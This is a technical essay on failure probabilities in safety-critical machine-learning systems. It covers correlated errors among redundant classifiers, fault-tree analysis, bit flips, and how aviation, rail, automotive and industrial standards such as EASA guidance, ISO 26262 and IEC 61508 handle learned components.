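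The multiplication fails if one cause can defeat both detectors, which engineers call *common-cause failure*. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the experience of the Large Hadron Collider, lists a common sensor, power supply, software process or maintenance procedure among the possible causes. If q_cc is the probability that a shared cause defeats both channels, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities when no shared cause is at work, then

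Pr(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁ · q₂.

When q₁ and q₂ are small, even a small q_cc dominates the sum. Engineers usually estimate it with the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, and its usual values are about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. For two detectors that each miss one sign in a thousand, it gives these results:

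| Share of misses in common (β) | Both detectors miss the sign | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 times |
| 100% | 10⁻³ | none |

With 10% of misses in common, a third detector that is subject to the same shared causes leaves the result at 10⁻⁴.

Two copies of one frozen network that read the same image should give the same output if the hardware works correctly. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) presented one image to a trained digit classifier 10,000 times and got identical scores every time. They then skipped their planned experiment with two identical networks, because they expected only random hardware upsets to make the two differ.

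### Programs written apart and networks trained apart

Software engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. They addressed it with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a voter picks the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of the assumption that such versions fail independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-interception program without communicating with each other. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures.

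A model that Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 explains why separate teams do not produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version chosen at random, from all the versions that developers might have written, fails on input x. This is the difficulty of x. A single version then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the operational profile, and two separately written versions both fail with probability

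E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is above zero and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams work separately.

The same formula applies to networks trained separately with the same recipe. Suppose 1% of sign images show glare, and a randomly chosen network misses 9% of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. The average miss probability is then about 10⁻³. Two networks both miss a sign with probability 0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵, about 80 times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their misses were independent.

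Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions developed by different methods. If the two methods have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the joint failure probability is E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would. Designers therefore have a reason to choose methods with different weaknesses, but they still have to show that the weaknesses differ.

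In practice, redundancy often reduces failures, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites work by Hatton showing that using several versions can be worthwhile even when their failures are not independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three programs written by AI agents cut the mean number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining different models gave less than half of the gain that independence would predict.

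### How often separate networks are wrong together

For image classifiers, researchers can count joint errors directly. Doran and Reif tested two small convolutional networks, which differed only in numerical precision, on 10,000 handwritten digits. The first was wrong on 0.42% of the digits and the second on 0.49%, and on 0.21% both gave the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, they would coincide on about 0.002%. A network with a different, fully connected architecture was wrong on 1.60% of the digits and shared 0.19% with the first convolutional network. The first network therefore shared about half of its errors with each of the other two, far more than the usual beta factors for hardware.

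In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five architectures on photographs of skin lesions, using five different splits of the data, and found 823 images that all the networks misclassified. To estimate how many to expect by chance, they shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping its number of errors fixed. The shuffled errors typically coincided on zero to three images.

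Cino and colleagues then showed six experienced dermatologists 190 of the hard images and 80 that every network had classified correctly, without the labels. The doctors' diagnoses matched the label for 29.6% of the hard images and 66.2% of the others. Some of the images were blurred. Wrong labels could also produce this pattern, but tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels whose source Cino and colleagues could trace. The result fits the idea that difficulty lies largely in the input, and suggests that a human checker may make some of the same errors as a network.

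The benefit of adding a second object detector depends on which one is added. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. They measured the average share of objects that at least one detector in a group handled correctly, counting both misses and false alarms as errors. YOLOv8n scored 80.6% alone, 85.5% with the closely related YOLOv11n, and 92.2% with FCOS, which has a different architecture.

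The two YOLO models were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, and at least one was wrong on 23.2%, so their separate error rates add up to 37.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most 3.6% of objects. For YOLOv8n and FCOS, the joint error was 7.8%, against at most 3.0% under independence. Using a different architecture lowered the ratio of the joint error to this maximum from about 4 to about 2.6, still well above 1.

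A real system cannot reach even these shares, because a voter has no information about which detector is right. The best single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588. Combining four detectors and accepting objects reported by at least two of them raised this to 0.609, but adding the fifth detector lowered it to 0.559.

More accurate models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of text models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Nearly all pairs chose the same wrong answer more often than chance, and the effect was stronger for accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. These are text models, but a similar effect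 is plausible for camera classifiers, because better training removes errors on ordinary pictures first and leaves errors on pictures that are hard for every model.

An engineer who wants to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for a pair of networks therefore has to test both on the same images and count the joint misses. The claim requires the usual 3 million independent images without a joint miss, so redundancy does not reduce the amount of testing. A second network can still lower the failure probability, but the engineer has to measure by how much.

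### Different sensors

A radar or a laser scanner offers more diversity than a second network on the same camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that the safety-critical errors of different sensors are approximately independent. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by metal objects, which do not affect cameras. In fog and heavy rain, cameras tend to miss objects, while laser scanners tend to report objects that are not there. Since misses and false alarms need separate calculations, weather that affects both sensors need not cause both to miss an object.

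The argument holds for low sun, which blinds a camera and leaves radar unaffected, but it does not cover the whole chain from sensor to decision. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and that a wrong calibration can shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the common factors behind insufficient performance but cannot remove them. Some tasks also have only one suitable sensor. For example, radar cannot read the symbol on a sign.

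### The Bremen railway study

Gleirscher and colleagues analysed a complete redundant design for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They set the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the SIL 3 limit, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

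The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses conventional image processing without machine learning, and the other uses a neural network. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no links between them. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module does too, and if both report one, the module uses the shorter of the two reported distances. A lasting disagreement between the channels triggers an error signal. The three modules differ in their training and image software, and the train brakes as soon as they stop agreeing.

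Dense fog, snow or a sandstorm can spoil the images from every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the sensors to detect this, because successive images then contain no distinct shapes or look like random noise. At least one channel should raise a fault, and the train stops.

For the remaining cases, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels are independent. A program finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer and records them as a grid of zeros and ones. The testers run both channels on the same sequence of images and compare the two series of grids with a chi-squared test, a standard check for association. If the grids are dependent, the developers retrain the network with other data or change its structure. Gleirscher and colleagues do not report a result from this test.

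The calculation then takes four steps.

1. Each channel misses an obstacle with an assumed probability of 0.04.
2. With independent channels, a module misses it with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
3. With independent modules, all three miss it with probability 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
4. Obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour, which gives a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

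This is about 290 times below the target. The same inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for a single module, although Gleirscher and colleagues report about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures are far above the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the three-module system is certifiable today with cameras alone.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the channels being independent. At two demands a day, the target allows the system to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Suppose 1% of each channel's misses had a cause that affected all six channels, such as a dark object at dusk in an otherwise clear picture. The probability of a shared miss would be 0.04 × 0.01 = 4 × 10⁻⁴ per obstacle, and the hazard rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the target. To stay within the target, the six channels could share no more than about three in 100,000 of their misses. A shared fraction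 (beta factor) of 1% is at the favourable end for hardware, and image classifiers share a far larger fraction of their misses.

Dependence inside a module matters much less than dependence between modules. If the two channels of each module shared a tenth of their misses but the modules stayed independent, a module would miss 0.0053 of obstacles and the system's hazard rate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the target. The proposed test examines the two channels of a module, while the claim that the modules are independent rests on their different training and software.

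The test also measures dependence between the detectors' grids, which can differ from dependence between their misses. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their grids may be dependent even if they seldom miss the same object, while detectors that rely on different parts of the image can still both miss a fallen tree at dusk. Counting joint misses on independent obstacle images would measure shared misses directly. Supporting 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million such images without a miss by the whole system.

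Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows the failure model to include remaining errors from machine learning. The design also reduces availability, since a false alarm from any one of the six channels can stop the train.

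### Comparison, retry, replacement and failure-rate tables

*Lockstep* comparison runs the same program on two processors simultaneously and stops the machine when their outputs differ. It relies on a fault making one processor deviate from the other. If a network misclassifies an image, two healthy processors running it produce the same wrong answer, so the comparator detects no difference. Voting among three processors misses the error for the same reason.

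*Retry* works when the fault has gone by the second attempt, as it usually has after a cosmic-ray upset during a calculation. If a deterministic classifier misreads an image, repeating the calculation on the same image gives the same error. Changing the image may help. Doran and Reif rotated 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misread through a full circle in steps of one degree. The network recognised every image at some angles, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. But the experimenters knew that the digit was an 8. A system in use has no way to determine which of the conflicting answers is right, and a confident wrong answer gives no sign that a retry is needed.

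Waiting for the next camera frame is the most practical form of retry, but correlation between frames limits its benefit. A camera in another position changes the image more than waiting for the next frame does. Nagao and Machida fed images from five cameras, spread over 1.2 metres, to copies of one detector. The share of objects that at least one copy handled correctly rose from 80.6% to 90.3%. However, when the system accepted every object that any camera reported, its mean average precision fell from 0.522 to 0.387. The scoring penalised the outer views because it counted only objects visible in the central camera as correct.

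Replacing a broken chip fixes the fault, but a new computer with the same weights has the same error region. Reliability engineers calculate the availability of a repairable unit as MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time), so getting a spare part in an hour instead of a day improves availability considerably. Repair time has no meaning when a detector misses a sign because of glare, since the detector works again as soon as the car leaves the glare. A mechanic who had replaced the computer would wrongly conclude that the new one had fixed the problem.

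Engineers use ageing curves to decide when to replace parts before the failure rate climbs, and how long to run new parts in the factory so that weak ones fail there. Neither practice helps with a fleet of identical networks, because no copy is weaker than the others and the weights are the same after 10,000 hours. If a fleet's error rate rises in its fifth year, engineers should look for changes in the roads, the signs or the cameras. Lenses do get scratched with age, which alters the images the network receives, so inspecting the sensors is still useful.

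Engineers who add up part failure rates from *failure-rate handbooks* such as MIL-HDBK-217 assume that parts of the same type behave alike and that a circuit fails when any part does. Neither assumption holds for networks. Two networks with the same number of layers and weights can have very different error probabilities because they were trained on different data. Layers also have no failure rates to add up, and adding a layer may lower the error probability. A handbook for networks would have to list error probabilities for particular weights under particular operational profiles, and each entry would need its own test.

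### One condition in 100,000 vehicles

The shared error region also affects how failures are distributed across a fleet. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive an hour a day accumulates 36.5 million hours a year. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, about four of their image chips fail each year, at unrelated times and places.

Suppose that on one evening a year, showers clear just before sunset over a region where 10,000 of the vehicles are on the road, and each of them misses one sign. This averages 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ misses per driving hour over the year. Random hardware faults with that average rate would cause about 27 misses a day across the fleet, seldom fewer than 15 or more than 40. The network instead causes all 10,000 on one day.

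The average leaves out two further differences. When hardware fails in one car, other drivers or their vehicles can often compensate. In the glare, all the cars approaching a junction from the same direction miss the sign, so a car behind does not correct the error of the one in front. The fleet's good record can also be misleading. If the evening falls in December, the fleet has by then driven more than 33 million hours without a miss, and the zero-error rule would put the rate below 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence. The real annual average is about 3,000 times higher. The rule assumes independent hours, but all the vehicles on one evening share the same weather. Counting the record as about 334 separate days gives a correct but much weaker bound, that fewer than about 1% of days bring such an event.

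Uniformity also makes repair easier. Engineers can replay the recorded image of a missed sign and reproduce the error exactly, which they often cannot do with an intermittent electrical fault. They can identify a weakness in every copy from one report and remove it from the whole fleet overnight with one update, whereas fixing a faulty connector across the fleet would require 100,000 workshop visits. Because the weights do not wear out, a successful repair does not need repeating as long as the operational profile stays the same.

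An update also distributes any new errors from retraining to every vehicle at once. Manufacturers can limit the damage by sending the new weights to a few thousand vehicles first. This catches common errors well, but a condition that occurs on one evening a year has only a 4% chance of appearing in a two-week trial.

### Storing the wrong answers in a table

A *Safety Net* corrects a network's known errors without retraining. The network handles the inputs it gets right, and a lookup table holds the right answer for each input it gets wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance programs, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. The original rules are tables that list the value of each piece of advice in each situation. Even a reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory,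 while a current flight computer has about 512 MB.

Each of the 40 networks in HCAS covers one combination of the time to closest approach and the previous advice. Its inputs are the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, which form a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points. Christensen and colleagues train and test the network on all of these points. They want it to memorise the training data because there are no other inputs to generalise to, though such a test would be worthless for a camera classifier. They then store every grid point where the network's advice differs from the original table, together with the right advice.

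In operation, the program rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the stored list. If the point is listed, the program returns the stored advice. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combined system gives the correct advice at every grid point, so its p is exactly zero on the grid. This is true however poor the network is, although a worse network requires a longer list.

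| System | Grid points the network gets right | Networks | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

VCAS has nine networks with about 4 million grid points each, so an error rate of 2.2% means about 800,000 corrections. A lookup and a network run together take well under a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system needs one answer per second. Christensen and colleagues offer an exhaustive check in place of the generalisation bound that European aviation guidance asks for.

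The guarantee covers only agreement with the original table at its grid points, so an error in the table would remain. Between grid points, the system's advice depends on the rounding, whereas the original programs interpolate. For an earlier Safety Net, Damour and colleagues divided the inputs of a similar system into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check agreement throughout each box. HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real collision-avoidance systems, which Christensen and colleagues estimate at up to 1.2 billion grid points per network.

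The method does not work for a camera classifier, because nobody can list all its possible images and no table gives the right answer for each one. Engineers could store the 10,000 images of missed signs that the fleet has recorded, but sensor noise would change some pixels in the next photograph of any of those signs, so it would match none of the stored images. Storing a region around each image would cover the noise, but the engineers would then have to show that the stored answer is right throughout the region. Rounding images to a coarse grid, as HCAS does with distances, would remove the details that distinguish one sign from another.

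### Flipped bits in the network's memory

Hardware faults can also affect the network itself. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues warn that deep networks are often vulnerable to *soft errors* because the processors that run them have large buffer memories. In a soft error, a particle flips a bit without damaging the chip.

The effect depends on which bit flips. The common 32-bit format stores a weight as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For a weight of 0.5, flipping the last fraction bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which almost never alters an answer. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the network is then likely to be wrong on a large share of images. Four of the five networks that Doran and Reif tested used single-bit weights, which cannot become enormous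 because a flip only switches them between two permitted values.

Suppose, for illustration, that the memory suffers 100 FIT per million bits and the network has a million 32-bit weights. The 32 million bits then have a combined rate of 3,200 FIT, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ flips per hour. If only flips in the highest exponent bit do harm, the rate of harmful flips is 1/32 of that, which is 100 FIT, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers can measure the harmful share for a particular network by *fault injection*, in which they flip a random bit in a copy of the weights, run a set of test images, restore the bit and repeat. If 300 of 10,000 flips change an answer on the test images, the share is 3%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

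An ordinary failure rate λ is appropriate here because particles arrive at a steady rate that does not depend on what the camera sees, and they strike each vehicle separately. In the fleet of 100,000 vehicles, these rates give about 117 flips a year, scattered like the chip failures, and about four of them do harm. The engineers can add this rate to those of the other electronic parts.

The usual hardware remedies also work against bit flips in a computer that runs a network. A flip during a calculation spoils one answer, and a retry gives the right one. A flip in a stored weight lasts until the computer reloads the weights, so a retry repeats the error. Forsberg and colleagues list radiation-resistant chips, three copies of the network with a vote, and error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the memory can find and repair a flipped one. They also describe a cheaper method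 by Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, who trained a small second network to recognise the effects of critical errors in the output of a large network that detects road signs. The second network works across successive similar images and is small enough for engineers to install three copies.

In lockstep, each processor holds its own copy of the weights, so comparing their outputs catches a harmful flip in one copy as soon as it makes the two disagree. If each copy has 10⁻⁷ harmful flips an hour and the system reloads both every hour, the probability that both are damaged in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁴. Even then, the comparator would detect the fault unless both copies gave the same wrong answer.

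## Putting both kinds of failure into one safety analysis

A machine with a learned classifier can fail because a part breaks or because the network is wrong. A safety objective applies to the hazardous event whatever its cause, so engineers have to decide how each cause contributes to the event's total probability. In aviation, they usually do this with a fault tree.

### A fault tree with one learned component

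A *fault tree* starts with the event that engineers want to prevent, the top event, and branches downward through gates into its causes. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so two independent causes with probabilities a and b give a + b − ab, or about a + b when both are small. Under an AND gate, all causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. The analyst then finds the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event, and adds up their probabilities.

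Consider an aircraft system that uses a camera and a classifier to warn the crew of vehicles crossing the taxiway. The top event is a crossing vehicle without a warning. Suppose engineers grade it as major, with a ceiling of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Two branches meet at an OR gate:

- The camera or computer fails without any sign that it has failed, at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- A vehicle crosses, which happens 0.5 times an hour, and the classifier misses it. Testing has given an upper confidence bound of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The AND gate gives 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

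The total is 10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, six times the target. (The hardware figure is slightly pessimistic, because a dead camera does no harm if someone notices it before the next vehicle crosses.)

Under normal aviation practice, the second branch would have no number, because software has an assurance level instead of a failure rate. According to the 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, the calculation accounts for digital equipment only through the reliability of its input data and of the hardware that runs the code. Engineers deal with development errors separately, through the system's architecture and through *common mode analysis*, a search for single errors that could defeat several channels.

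Under this convention, the tree gives 10⁻⁵ per hour and the warning system just meets its target, so whether the design passes depends on whether the classifier counts as ordinary software.

### Assurance alone, a number, or both

One position is to treat a deployed model as software and assign random failures only to the hardware that runs it. A joint committee of the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is taking this approach in an industry standard it is writing for machine learning in aviation. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of the committee's slides presented at an FAA meeting, describes the model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This approach keeps the existing system-level standards as they are, which the committee presents as an advantage. It also avoids putting a weakly supported failure probability for the model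 next to well-measured hardware failure rates.

It is hard to define "correct" for a network that is certain to be wrong on some inputs. The same slides call the approach performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors, so a correct model is one that meets its threshold. Suppose the threshold for the taxiway classifier allows one miss in 1,000 vehicles. A model that just meets it misses 5 × 10⁻⁴ vehicles an hour, 50 times the ceiling, but these misses don't appear in the fault tree. To keep the miss rate under the ceiling, engineers have to derive the threshold from the ceiling and the demand rate. That is the same calculation as in the fault tree, so the analysis still uses a failure probability, now as part of the requirement.

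A second position is to add an event called "insufficient performance" to the fault tree and give it a probability. The classifier's misses are then measured in the same unit as hardware failures, so engineers can see which branch to spend money on. The objection is that the probability is only as reliable as the testing behind it. Developers may have reused the test set, accepted wrong labels, or run the test on a desktop computer and so missed a fault in the code that prepares images on the aircraft.

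The third position combines the two, using assurance for how developers produce the network and its evidence, and a probability for the errors that remain. Kläs and colleagues build their safety argument this way, and Pai expects aviation authorities to ask for both. The parts of the taxiway system would then enter the analysis as follows.

| Part | How it fails | What the analyst enters |
|---|---|---|
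| Camera and computer | Breakdown, flipped bits | Failure rate λ |
| Ordinary code around the network | Programming errors | Assurance level, no number |
| Frozen weights | Inputs in the error region | Demand rate × bound on p, plus assurance of data and training |
| Domain monitor | Lets unsuitable inputs through | Share of such inputs × share that the monitor misses |

Doing both is the most expensive of the three options, but also the most defensible for a classifier on which safety depends. The two halves cover different faults. A test of 30,000 vehicles gives little evidence about a bug that appears only after eight hours of running, and a review of the training process can't show how often the network misses a fuel truck. Strength in one half therefore doesn't make up for weakness in the other, though applicants will be tempted to offer, for instance, a good test result in exchange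 for a lower assurance level.

### EASA's route from metrics to a probability

EASA's concept paper sets out what the agency expects to require, but it is not binding. In objective SA-01, EASA asks applicants to carry out a safety assessment of every system that contains machine learning and to address the issues specific to machine learning. Under "anticipated means of compliance", EASA says that if the assessment needs numbers, the performance metrics should provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode.

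Test results are only part of the estimate. The paper separates the *in-sample error*, which developers measure on the data they have, from the *out-of-sample error*, which is the expected error on new inputs. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Applicants bound this gap and use the bound to set a margin on the performance they require. The figures below are illustrative and follow the nine steps of the paper's example, applied to the taxiway warning.

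1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the network and the ordinary processing around it. Here the network labels single images, and a simple program warns the crew after several detections.
2. List the failure modes: a missed vehicle, a false vehicle, a late warning.
3. Choose metrics and provisional thresholds, such as a miss on at most 3% of images that contain a vehicle.
4. Work out how each metric translates into a probability of the failure mode.
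5. Bound the generalisation gap and set margins. If developers measure 2% and the gap is at most one percentage point, they have to plan for 3%.
6. Translate the metric again, with the margin included.
7. Analyse how the later processing changes the probability. Here it turns misses per image into misses per vehicle.
8. Find the conditions in which errors are high, and propose limits on use, changes to the architecture or other remedies.
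9. Derive the safety requirements.

The argument depends most on step 7, which reduces the failure rate from 3% of images to 10⁻⁴ of vehicles. This 300-fold improvement is credible only if developers measure it on complete approaches, because errors in neighbouring images are correlated. According to the paper, such processing usually improves performance. Step 5 allows bounds based on either the model's complexity or evaluation data. For a deep network, only bounds based on evaluation data are tight enough to be useful, so a fresh test set is still necessary.

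EASA adds that these errors are averages and that applicants should account for this. Suppose all the misses behind the figure of 10⁻⁴ occur in a condition that affects 0.2% of crossings. The classifier then misses 5% of vehicles in that condition, or 0.025 vehicles an hour for an aircraft taxiing in it, which is 500 times the average. The official ceilings are averages too, so the tree can meet them with accurate numbers even if some flights carry nearly all the risk. Of the nine steps, only step 8 checks for such flights.

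Two further instructions add branches to the tree. The first is that applicants should monitor whether inputs lie inside the operational design domain and provide safe behaviour when they do not. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call this check an essential prerequisite in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics developer Daedalean, because guarantees on unseen data hold only for the distribution that developers identified. If one vehicle in 1,000 crosses in conditions outside the domain, the monitor recognises 90% of these cases and the network fails on the rest, the tree gains 0.5 × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, as much as all the misses inside the domain. The second instruction is that, where functions are duplicated, applicants should check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

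EASA also divides uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and quantitative assessments should allow for it conservatively. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when the training data do not cover the whole domain, and EASA leaves it to the process requirements for learning. Unforeseen conditions, such as low sun on a wet surface, fall under epistemic uncertainty. The calculation therefore has no separate entry for the weakness that is hardest to find. The process meant to catch it depends on judging whether a dataset is complete, and the study that EASA commissioned found no adequate method for doing that.

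In a footnote, the agency acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analyses "is challenging" and refers to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues.

### Why the highest levels are excluded

For now, EASA will not accept applications whose learned components contain any item at development assurance level A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for some of the hardest objectives.

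The limit is also close to the point where testing becomes impractical. The table assumes 0.5 demands an hour, allocates the whole ceiling to the classifier, and pairs each level with its usual failure condition.

| Level | Failure condition | Ceiling per hour | Highest miss probability per demand | Demands without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1,500 |
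| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 billion |

An airline could record 150,000 vehicle crossings in 300,000 flight hours, but nobody will collect 15 million independent crossings for a single version of a network. The FAA also does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic event. If regulators treat a classifier's miss as such a failure, the miss must not form a cut set by itself under a catastrophic top event, whatever its probability.

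### Which metric belongs to which failure

EASA leaves the choice of metrics to the applicant. *AI Safety* (Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi, 2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, addresses this choice for binary classifiers, which give one of two answers. It connects the usual performance metrics directly to the classifier's failure modes, then works backward from the failure modes to set safety requirements on the metrics before development starts.

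For the taxiway warning, the probability of a miss per demand is 1 − recall, where *recall* is the share of real vehicles that the system reports. Keeping that probability at or below 10⁻⁴ requires a recall of at least 99.99%. False warnings depend on a different metric, the share of empty scenes that the system reports as containing a vehicle. If the system classifies 1,000 independent empty scenes an hour and is wrong on one in 10,000, it gives 0.1 false warnings an hour. False warnings belong in a second fault tree with its own top event, such as needless hard braking.

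An engineer who finds only accuracy or precision in a test report cannot fill in either tree without also knowing how common vehicles were in the test data. *Accuracy*, the share of all answers that are right, would be 99.95% for a system that never reported a vehicle, because only about one scene in 2,000 contains one. *Precision*, the share of warnings that are true, is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, at an airport with a crossing every two hours, and 33% for the same network at an airport with a crossing every 20 hours.

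### The European and industry documents since 2024

The first of two further EASA texts is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment dated 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act with what EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related ones. Both restrictions match the 2024 paper's caution, and the second keeps the rules focused on frozen models. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

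The other text is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where a human may be remote or absent. The announcement mentions no change to how a probability enters the safety assessment. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) still lists "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" among the evidence it expects, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they make that link.

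mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed issue, reports that an AI system could earn a reduction of one assurance level if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The 2024 paper allowed no reduction inside learned components. If the final text keeps the idea, applicants will need credible estimates of the accidents prevented and the accidents caused, both of which depend on the operational profile.

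The industry standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. In August 2025, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases due in June 2027. The first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C, the same ceiling as EASA's. Applicants in the United States have no settled standard either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, recommends developing AI-specific standards and certification processes, and better methods for handling uncertainty in models.

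### Cars and industrial plant

Standards outside aviation also give random hardware failures a number, and differ in what they do with a learned component.

| Document | Hardware | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars, functional safety) | Target failure rate, 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D | As software: methods that get stricter with the integrity level, no probability |
| ISO 21448 (cars, safety of the intended functionality) | Outside its scope | Acceptance criteria and validation targets, which may be numerical and which the manufacturer chooses |
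| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars, AI) | Considers hardware faults in AI elements | Safety requirements and an assurance argument, without a common error limit |
| IEC 61508 (industrial plant) | Failure limit for each SIL | As software: a graded "systematic capability", no general failure rate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety) | Refers to existing standards | Classes of AI technology and use, no error limit |

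ISO 21448, published in 2022, comes closest to covering the "insufficient performance" event. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. The manufacturer sets an acceptable risk and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of driving hours without a hazardous event. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁷ events per hour at 95% confidence would take 30 million such hours if the manufacturer relied on driving alone.

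ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, combines the two car standards for AI components, covering inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and hardware faults. Manufacturers still have to set the acceptable error rate themselves. IEC 61508 is the most restrictive, and its 2010 edition lists AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report with no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into what existing functional-safety standards can cover, what could be covered with additional methods, and what cannot be covered either way.

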